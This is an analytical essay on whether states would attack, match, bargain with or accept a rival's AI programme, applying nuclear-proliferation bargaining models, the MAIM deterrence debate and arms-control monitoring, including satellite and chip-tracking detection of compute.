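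The work inside such buildings is much harder to assess. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises one attempt, in which a small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers.

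According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI itself. An analyst who counted Anthropic's chips would therefore have missed it. Testing the models on sale might not have revealed it either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

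The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The transparency-security trade-off therefore arose even between an American company and an evaluator to which it had given access. A company would have more reason to withhold such evidence from a rival state.

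Debs and Monteiro use one detection probability for the whole investment. With AI, a rival may be almost certain to see the spending and still not know how much power it will bring, so it is unsure about B. Suppose B is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, and a preventive war is worthwhile only if B exceeds 0.10. The average is 0.15, so the watching state attacks, although half the time B is only 0.05 and the war is not worthwhile. This differs from a mistaken preventive attack because the target really is investing. The watching state could also make the opposite error if the larger figure were 0.13. The average would then be 0.09, and the state would hold back even when B was 0.13 and it would have attacked had it known.

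A rival can still learn something by counting chips, since better methods need computing power to run on. A government may also learn more from spies inside a company than METR could publish. Nuclear programmes had hidden parts too, such as Iraq's enrichment work. But Iraq had to build plants for that work, whereas an AI developer can test a better method on machines it already has.

### When the strongest state invests most

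The United States and Israel could attack nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran because none of those countries could do them comparable harm. In AI, the United States has the most compute, and it also has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. China, the main state watching US investment, has nuclear weapons too, so it can threaten terrible damage but would suffer the same in return.

If the watching state would lose more in a nuclear war than it could ever lose because of AI, it will concede regardless of what it detects. The profitability and secrecy of the investment then do not affect the chance of war, though they still affect agreements and how much each side spends.

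The leader also has less room to gain. If the United States could already get 0.7 of the prize by fighting, AI could add at most 0.3 per period, while a state that starts at 0.3 could add up to 0.7. Other things equal, a weaker state's investment could therefore bring a larger shift in power, which would give its rival more reason to attack.

This argument may understate what the weaker state would lose. The last 0.3 could include its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, or the survival of its government. Losing either could matter more to Chinese leaders than losing everything the United States could take from them now.

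The United States is also watching China, and this case is closer to the nuclear pattern because the stronger state is trying to hold back the weaker one. China's nuclear weapons still make an attack very dangerous, but the United States can slow China's programme at far less risk by restricting the chips it needs. According to Stewart, China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. Chinese firms that rent foreign compute are also exposed, since a foreign government could order the supplier to cut them off. Iraq's nuclear programme had no similar dependence on American enrichment plants.

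### Copying and catching up

In the basic nuclear models, only one state can build nuclear weapons, and its advantage lasts. AI developers, by contrast, can often follow a leader by reading its research, hiring its staff or training on the output of its models. Epoch AI researchers tested a model from one such follower, the Chinese GLM 5.3, which anyone can download. In a controlled test, it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, a task that had recently required either considerable human expertise or special access to a frontier model. Bogaart and colleagues treat this as evidence that advanced hacking abilities are spreading, although the researchers could not repeat the result on Chrome.

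A short lead is worth much less than a permanent one. If both states value a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain this year, a lead that lasts one year is worth a tenth of a permanent lead, and one that lasts five years is worth 41 per cent. If a lead brings 0.3 of the prize per year, a permanent lead is worth 2.7 today, and a rival would accept war losses of 1 to prevent it, whereas a one-year lead is worth only 0.27, and the rival does better to wait and copy.

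Fast copying therefore makes preventive war less likely. It also makes a buy-off deal between two states less useful, because a third state could build what the two had agreed not to build.

A leader keeps its lead if the follower always stays the same distance behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. The leader can therefore make copying harder, and it can also keep its best models private. If progress doubles in speed, a nine-month delay leaves a follower as far behind as an 18-month delay did before. But if armed forces take years to adopt new systems, a gap of a few months between developers may never make a difference on the battlefield.

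### A danger to the builder

Models of nuclear proliferation treat a finished bomb as a gain for its owner, but even an AI developer sees danger in succeeding. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

As in the models of AI races, a loss of control would harm both states. Profits make a state more willing to build, but this danger can offset some of that effect. Suppose, with the prize in one period worth 1, that a controlled system would bring the investing state 0.30 in bargaining power and that the project earns 0.04 in profit whether or not the state keeps control. There is a 10 per cent chance that it loses control and suffers a harm of 3. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.04 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.01, so it narrowly chooses to build. If it estimated the harm at 3.2 instead, its expected gain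 would be −0.01, and it would not build even without a threat from its rival.

Shared danger makes the investing state more cautious but its rival more willing to attack. If the rival would suffer the same harm of 3, its expected loss from the project is 0.27 + 0.30 = 0.57, compared with 0.30 if control were certain. It would therefore accept almost twice the losses from a war to stop the project. The balance depends on which state takes the danger more seriously, and the most dangerous combination is an investing state that dismisses the risk and a rival that believes in it.

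But the investing state's restraint may not last if it expects its rival to build anyway, as in Tan's model. The rival's extra motive to attack is also weaker if it is building a similar system itself, because destroying its competitor's would leave much of the danger in place. An attack to remove that danger makes most sense for a state that has stopped its own work, or that thinks it can control a system its rival cannot.

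The table sets out how each difference changes what the nuclear models would predict.

| How AI differs | Assumption it changes | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The investment can be profitable, and private firms make most of it | Building has a net cost, which an attack would waste | Threats deter less, and not at all if the profits survive an attack |
| Civilian and military uses look alike and are widespread | Clear evidence of investment is also evidence of arming | Deterrence and verified limits are harder |
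| Capability rises by degrees | There is a last stage, and everyone learns when it ends | An attack is less likely at any given moment, unless the watching state foresees the whole build-up |
| Buildings are visible, but methods and internal models are not | One detection probability covers the whole investment | A rival sees the spending but may overestimate or underestimate the shift |
| The largest investor is the strongest state and has nuclear weapons | Attacking costs less than the shift it would prevent | War is less likely, and the shift goes ahead |
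| Rivals can copy or follow quickly | Only one state builds, and its advantage lasts | Preventive war is less likely, but deals between two states achieve less |
| An uncontrolled system could harm its builder | The finished capability benefits its owner | The builder has more reason for restraint, and its rival has more reason to attack |

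## Whether threats of force would stop a rival's AI programme

Attacking a nuclear power's AI programme would be extremely dangerous, but some analysts expect states to threaten to do so anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled it might dominate every other state, so they expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to producing it.

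Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats this as a forecast that states will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and will therefore use force to prevent it. In bargaining terms, the forecast rests on a commitment problem. If a state could trust its rival to share the benefits of superintelligence, it would much rather let the rival build it than risk nuclear war, but nobody could make a dominant state keep such a promise.

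Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also defend MAIM as a policy in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They want states to discuss what kinds of AI development they would not tolerate, to try mild sabotage before harsher measures, and to build up ways of verifying each other's conduct. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it succeeded. MAIM is therefore close to Debs and Monteiro's model, in which the prospect of an attack deters a visible investment. For MAIM to work, rivals must see a bid for dominance in time and be able to stop it without unacceptable losses. The state making the bid must also believe the threat and expect to gain by holding back.

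### Seeing a bid in time

Hendrycks and Khoja think the activity most worth deterring is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique written with Delaney, Wildeford doubts that one state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

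In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. David Abecassis adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if it proved faster. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

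The danger is real, but a threat of force may still fail to stop a rival's AI programme. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state with a good chance of escaping detection will sometimes invest no matter what its rival threatens. Recursive self-improvement might also have no clear beginning, because AI already does part of the research at leading developers and its share could grow gradually.

Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a system of mutual sabotage needs security strong enough to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the AI, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch the work and disrupt it. They think frontier projects are probably visible and vulnerable enough today, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they say this could change.

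Even successful sabotage might prolong a dangerous period. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the main risk of war comes from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals' AI can do. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. MAIM would slow development, so the case for it is much stronger if Brundage is right than if Kreps is.

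### Stopping it at a bearable cost

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier AI is easy to disrupt because it depends on very large data centres that are hard to put underground, most developers have weak security, and a few suppliers make the best hardware. Better protection would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on the race. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a war that did not start over AI.

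Damaging a data centre is much easier than ending a national programme. Karl Mueller, writing for Perry World House and RAND, notes that the American AI industry is so large and varied that an attacker would struggle to cripple it. Attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less. Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a programme than to end it, and the threat of a delay may not deter a rival much.

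Suppose building a system costs a fifth of what it would be worth to its owner, who discounts future value by 10% a year. Sabotage that delays the system by a year would reduce its value by only a tenth. Leaving repairs aside, the owner would still build it unless it expected a delay of more than 15 years. A short delay matters more in a close race, because losing nine months would erase a nine-month lead. Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage would delay superintelligence by some years, not stop it permanently, so that states could set up a more reliable system of verification.

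Sabotage also risks starting a wider war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this risk comes from the race itself, and that a known sequence of steps from mild to severe sabotage would reduce it. Barnett and Scher are less confident. Using their own judgement, they rate the risk of war as high if states threaten sabotage and low if states have agreed to halt frontier AI.

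Analysts also disagree about whether states should protect their AI from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against some kinds of protection, because a rival that had lost hope of disrupting a project or stealing its results might choose outright war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient so that attacks on it look pointless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours resilience, combined with mutual restraint. Resilience would keep the peace if a rival gave up once limited sabotage stopped working, but it could provoke a larger attack if the rival believed its survival was at stake.

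### Believing the threat

Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis doubt that governments have enough foresight to consider drastic action against a rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber forces routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. That routine work is a good reason to expect preparations, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a president or party leader would order an attack on a nuclear power.

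Some critics say MAIM lacks redlines, meaning clear thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without them. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. But a state can easily avoid blacking out the American power grid, whereas AI companies move towards a vague threshold in the course of ordinary business, and their government might not realise they had crossed it.

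Wildeford and Delaney also argue that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this does not matter, because sabotage can stop a project even if the saboteur stays hidden. They are right that it can, but they also want early, mild sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that takes the sabotage for an accident will not learn this, and if it blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against that country. Secrecy also makes sabotage more tempting because, as Mueller notes, threats of retaliation may do little to deter a state that expects its attack to remain hidden.

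### What a state gains by holding back

Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the state might as well keep the programme and risk an attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat works because an attack would waste the cost of building, but that loss matters little if the AI has already paid for itself.

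Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. Threats aimed at intelligence recursion would encourage that state to use less dangerous methods. It would also have to spend on protection, leaving less for research. If it refused all talks and kept going, its rivals would have better grounds for stronger action, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue in the face of such a response. These arguments support a more modest claim than the original one, that threats could slow a rival and change its methods.

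Mueller stresses that states must also offer something in return for restraint. Rewards work best when they last only as long as the other side behaves well, like the payments in Spaniel's buy-off deals. The United States could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure rivals, but private companies own most of it and much of it is duplicated. Mueller also sees a conflict between being as well protected as possible and reassuring rivals by being vulnerable.

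Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as the route to an agreement, because wary rivals would not accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations. But each state would still have to believe that its rivals would leave it alone if it complied, because it would gain nothing by holding back if they would sabotage its AI anyway.

### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest reject the assumption that a state could never trust a rival with superintelligence. They use games to model what the leading state, which they take to be the United States, could do to reassure a rival that might otherwise attack.

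Only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal that reduces its own payoff by m, and its rival then decides whether to attack. An attack reduces each state's payoff by c. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage. If the leader doesn't use the advantage, both states get zero. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is more than c, while an aggressive leader gains V_D and a restrained one gains nothing.

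Spending money in advance does not reassure the rival. An aggressive leader has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it will pay any amount that a restrained leader would. A later payment that the leader must make whatever it does fails for the same reason. A payment m that the leader must make only if it uses its advantage does reassure the rival, provided m is at least V_D. Even an aggressive leader then holds back, so the rival doesn't need to know which type it faces. A deposit that the leader gets back only if it doesn't use its advantage has the same effect.

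The penalty for breaking a promise would probably have to be enormous. Patell and Guest mention a survey experiment by Takei in which the prospect of damage to a state's reputation made its assurances more credible. But a state that dominated the world might care little about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. That country would seize the chips if the United States broke its word. However, powerful AI might make the United States so rich that it could afford to lose the chips, or so strong that it could take them back.

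Changes of government create another difficulty. If a restrained leader might become aggressive with probability p before it gains the advantage, the rival waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B

Suppose domination would be five times as bad for the rival as war. The rival would then attack if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance that American policy would turn aggressive. The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal after a change of president, so a rival could easily put the chance that high.

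Uncertainty about the technology makes reassurance easier. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one for conquest. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance and treats them as independent. It then puts its chance of being dominated at 12.5 per cent, below the 20 per cent at which it would attack. At 60 per cent each, the chance rises to 21.6 per cent, and it attacks. But if reassurance lowered its estimate of hostile American intentions from 60 to 50 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 18 per cent and it would not attack. Modest measures might therefore be enough when a rival is only just above its threshold, even though no available measure would reassure a rival that was certain of all three.

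The game leaves out bargaining, the rival's option to build its own AI, and the chance that its attack fails, all of which matter. If an attack worked only half the time, the rival would wait until it saw a 40 per cent chance of domination.

### Who would be most likely to attack

Burdette and Demelash study which conditions raise the pressure for a preventive attack. One version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. A state seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to prevent a rival's.

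One possible reason, based on Patell and Guest's condition, is that a state that already had AGI might expect it to limit the damage from retaliation. If the state's expected loss from war fell from 1 to 0.2, and it would still lose 5 if its monopoly ended, a 4 per cent chance of that happening would be enough to justify an attack. This situation resembles the nuclear cases, in which much stronger states attacked Iraq and Syria. The calculation also suggests that the danger may continue after one state wins the race.

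Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the technology. The newsletter Import AI takes the RAND study to mean that war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI, which creates a dilemma for anyone who briefs officials on what AI might do. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but notes that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it because doing so attracts investment. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI might either increase the pressure to act early or discourage leaders from taking great risks against an unclear danger.

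Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each economy gains 5 if neither state sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gains 6 and the other gains nothing. Each state then does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Root finds that mutual sabotage becomes still more attractive if AGI might produce "wonder weapons", if states can strike first, or if they play the game repeatedly. The effect of repetition is surprising, because the prospect of future punishment usually makes cooperation easier in such games.

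Root's result counts against MAIM, because sabotage happens in his basic game but doesn't deter anything. But the game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so neither state can make its sabotage depend on what the other does. MAIM requires a state to attack if its rival bids for dominance and otherwise leave it alone. Root's game is therefore a better guide to what happens if states can't tell when a rival is holding back. When he adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals, cooperation becomes possible. In a separate RAND model, states weigh the benefit of reaching AGI first against such dangers, including a conflict between great powers.

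Role-playing also provides some evidence. In the game Intelligence Rising, about four teams play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and technology companies. *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (Axios, 2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's designers say this concern has grown over time. They also found that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI without stopping it and made relations less stable. The game shows that people in this position consider attacking, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often real governments would attack, because players do not face the consequences of the wars they start.

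### Accepting a rival's rise

States have often let a rival overtake them without a fight. Britain accepted American leadership in the first half of the 20th century. The Soviet Union gave up its control of eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up in 1991 without a major war. Britain, France and the Netherlands lost their empires, in many places without fighting a large war to keep them.

The political scientist Graham Allison counted sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war. But all twelve wars began before any state had nuclear weapons. The count also depends on which rivalries are included, so it can't be used to calculate the odds of war over AI.

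Many of the peaceful cases differ from the one that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Britain did not expect the United States to threaten its survival, and the European empires were giving up distant territory. The Soviet bomb is harder to explain for those who expect an attack, because the United States let a hostile rival end its nuclear monopoly and held back again while the Soviet Union developed the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. This is evidence against the finding that a state is most likely to attack to preserve a monopoly, although one monopoly is limited evidence.

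American missile defence is a closer parallel to superintelligence, because a perfect shield would have removed the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. Decades of research into such defences did not lead to a Soviet attack. One explanation is that they never worked well enough to be worth going to war to stop. Leaders who doubted that AI could neutralise their nuclear weapons would have the same reason to wait. Fearon supports such doubts. He argues that nuclear states would remain vulnerable to each other, and concludes that the first state to reach AGI would gain only limited power to coerce another nuclear power.

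China may also have positive reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control AGI built by a private company.

### When each response makes sense

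A state watching a rival's AI programme can attack, match the rival's investment, bargain or acquiesce. Its best choice depends largely on how likely it thinks the rival would be to dominate it if it did nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that domination would mean a loss of 10 for the state. An attack would mean a loss of 3, including the risk of a wider war, and would have a 90 per cent chance of preventing domination. Matching would mean a loss of 1 and would halve the chance of domination. A well-monitored deal would mean a loss of 1.5 from concessions and monitoring, and would cut the chance of domination by 80 per cent. The table shows the range of probabilities of domination over which each response is best.

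| Circumstances | Acquiesce | Match | Bargain | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal is enforceable | Below 20% | 20–50% | – | Above 50% |
| As above, but attacks work only half the time | Below 20% | Above 20% | – | Never |
| No deal is enforceable, and the rival's nuclear weapons raise the cost of attack to 8 | Below 20% | Above 20% | – | Never |
| No deal is enforceable, and the state cannot match | Below 33% | – | – | Above 33% |
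| As above, and the rival's nuclear weapons raise the cost of attack to 8 | Below 89% | – | – | Above 89% |
| A well-monitored deal is possible | Below 19% | Never | Above 19% | Never |

In this example, the watching state usually responds to a serious threat by matching its rival if the rival can retaliate or has a programme that is hard to destroy. It is likely to attack when domination seems probable, force would work with tolerable consequences, and it has no better alternative. Against a nuclear-armed rival, it attacks only if it can't match the rival and is almost certain of being dominated. Hendrycks and Khoja think leaders could reach that point, but Fearon's argument implies that they would be wrong to.

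Whether bargaining is the best choice depends on how much of the danger a deal would remove. If poor monitoring meant that the deal removed only 30 per cent, matching the rival's investment would always be better than bargaining. The rival must also want the deal, and profits from AI would lead it to demand more in return.

A state is also more likely to attack if it can't match its rival. In the example without nuclear weapons, such a state attacks once the chance of domination reaches 33 per cent, rather than 50 per cent. A leader that keeps advanced chips from a rival makes it harder for the rival to catch up, but also removes the rival's main alternative to force.

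## Whether monitoring AI investment calms a rivalry or invites attack

In the last example, a well-monitored deal was the watching state's best response to a serious threat, even where an attack would probably have worked. Yet states have rarely made such deals. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this puzzling because a state that is not arming could prove it by letting its rival inspect it. They attribute the rarity to the transparency-security trade-off, the danger that a rival will use what it learns against the state it is inspecting.

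### A state that chooses how much to show

In each period of their model, the watching state either acts against the investing state or offers it a division of the prize. The action can be a war, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. These are equivalent in the model because each is costly and keeps the investing state from gaining power. If the watching state makes an offer, the investing state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to spend k on arming. An attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and success is visible to everyone. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the investing state is open. But openness may also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict.

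Without a deal, the investing state arms and stays closed to inspection. Coe and Vaynman point out that the rival already expects the arming, so the secrecy instead keeps the rival from learning other things that would help it in a fight. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence about what it is building.

In a deal, the watching state makes larger concessions and the investing state does not arm. If either catches the other cheating, the deal ends. A deal without inspections is possible if

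δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

G is the total the two states save by making a deal, W is what the investing state could get by fighting once it had armed, and V is what it gets if the deal collapses, all in present value. The right side is the investing state's expected gain from one attempt to cheat, and the left side is the most it can lose by trying. The watching state can offer up to G as a reward for compliance, and withdraws that reward if the arming succeeds or if it detects a failed attempt.

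In the example from the model of staged programmes, each attempt to arm costs 0.1 and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Without a deal, the watching state attacks, which leaves its rival with nothing (V = 0) and destroys value worth 2 today (G = 2). Once armed, the rival could get 4 by fighting (W = 4). With δ at 0.9, a deal needs a detection probability of at least 18 per cent per period. If arming were free, the deal would need 25 per cent, as in Coe's model of late buy-off deals.

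If spies and satellites cannot provide that much, the investing state has to admit inspectors, and the deal must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it. The security requirement is that the watching state must still prefer the deal to attacking a rival it now knows more about. The investing state must also prefer keeping the inspectors to expelling them and arming. The table shows how the requirements interact in the example.

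| Watching state's payoff per period from attacking an open rival | Detection probability a deal needs |
|---|---|
| 0.80 (inspectors learn nothing of military use) | 18% |
| 0.85 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 61% |
| 0.93 | 98% |
| 0.94 or more | no level is enough |

As an attack becomes more attractive, the watching state has to keep more of the prize to accept peace. That leaves less to reward the investing state for compliance, so inspections have to catch more cheating for a deal to hold. Suppose limited inspections would catch half of cheating and raise the watching state's payoff from attacking to 0.90, while thorough inspections would catch 90 per cent and raise it to 0.94. Neither level of inspection can support a deal, although both states would be better off with a deal than without.

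If inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough to support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Debs and Monteiro's result, that uncertainty about a rival's investment can lead to war, therefore depends on something stopping the rival from dispelling that uncertainty. Coe and Vaynman think the obstacle is that the watching state can't promise not to exploit what it learns. Their result assumes that monitoring costs almost nothing to run and never produces a false alarm. They accept that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied. Their main results still hold in an extension where both states can arm and inspect each other, as the United States and China would.

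The severity of the trade-off depends on which sites inspectors must visit and what other secrets are kept there. To verify a ban on producing nuclear material, inspectors must visit a few large plants. Verifying a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

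Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. In Iraq, spying alone could not support a deal. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and outsiders learned of some of its remaining secrets only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Inspectors would have had to enter Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and question the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

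In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Gregory Koblentz, whose research Coe and Vaynman rely on, finds that almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved sites that were sensitive in this way. This pattern fits their explanation better than one based only on officials' fear of punishment for past lies, because that fear should have led to obstruction at ordinary factories too. Most American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

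Debs and Monteiro argued that inspectors could never prove that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, proved this at modest cost, although by then there was no regime left to protect. Their further claim, that the war would not have happened without the trade-off, is less secure. It assumes that the American government cared more about disarming Saddam than removing him, when it had been trying to remove him for years.

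Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. States could quickly turn conscripts and civilian aircraft factories to military use. The powers knew how to monitor limits on armies and air forces because Allied inspectors had done it successfully in defeated Germany. But Britain refused the same inspections because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". It feared that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

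In the Cold War, most arms agreements covered weapons that each side could count with its own satellites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception because those missiles moved on trucks and could be hidden. The United States first proposed inspections at any place and time, then decided it could not accept them at its own sites. In later talks it proposed stationing inspectors at a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Soviet politics also changed in other ways between the two rounds of talks, so the sensor does not fully explain the agreement. But the two sides were still arguing over inspections after they had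 settled the limits, which suggests that monitoring was a separate obstacle.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman show that the trade-off was sometimes severe in each setting, and infer that it explains a substantial part of the failure to control arms. They chose the cases to cover different periods and weapons, so the cases are not a representative sample of arms races.

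### What a rival does with what it learns

The case for monitoring rests on Debs and Monteiro's result that good enough detection prevents both hidden investment and mistaken preventive attacks.

One argument against monitoring is that it reveals targets. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 deal with Iran gave inspectors broad access to reactors and enrichment plants but none to military bases, and they suggest that access to the bases would have given the United States useful information for an attack. Iran might not have accepted a deal without this limit, which critics called a gap. When Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, they bombed sites that international inspectors had been visiting. The attackers already knew where the main plants were, so the attack does not show that inspections helped them, but it still gives other governments a reason to worry about whom they let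 in.

Accurate information can also provoke an attack that would not otherwise have happened. In an earlier example, a watching state that would go to war only over a shift above 0.10 held back when its rival's programme was equally likely to bring a shift of 0.05 or 0.13. If an inspection revealed the true shift, the state would attack half the time. If the larger possible shift were 0.25 instead of 0.13, the state would attack without an inspection, and an inspection would prevent half of those attacks. Whether information calms the watching state therefore depends on whether the state would have attacked without it.

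In Bas and Coe's model, news about how close a programme is to success can reassure or alarm. A state that learns it is far behind may give up the race or, if it fears domination, consider force. A state that is behind also has reason to refuse inspections, because its rival might press harder after seeing its weakness. Britain, with little to show, was in this position.

### What outsiders can see of an AI build-up

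The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that satellite images show a data centre's main halls, electrical substations, cooling equipment and generators. Analysts can use these images to check companies' claims. In April 2025 a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs revealed 35 gas turbines where the company had permission for 15.

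Estimates of capacity are rougher. Analysts used the cooling equipment visible at Colossus to estimate its power at between 200 and 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published figure of 300. Satellite images do not show the number or type of chips inside, though pictures taken during construction may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. Once a site is running, little changes in the images except the cars in the car park. The Federation of American Scientists also considers these images poorly suited to finding data centres whose locations are not already known.

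According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), finding a hidden site is the hardest part of enforcing a limit on compute. Sites become much harder to recognise when they have less computing power than about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

| Computing power, in H100 equivalents | Power use | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant unusually large for the building |
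| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The threshold rests on one public test of a computer program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but their task would be harder if a government were trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Colossus had about 200,000 chips in 2025. A state would therefore find it hard to hide a site that could compete with the largest ones, but it could try to link several smaller sites.

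Investigators can also use sales records to look for hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough and high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of buildings, because a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had them. New chips are easier to track, since only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them.

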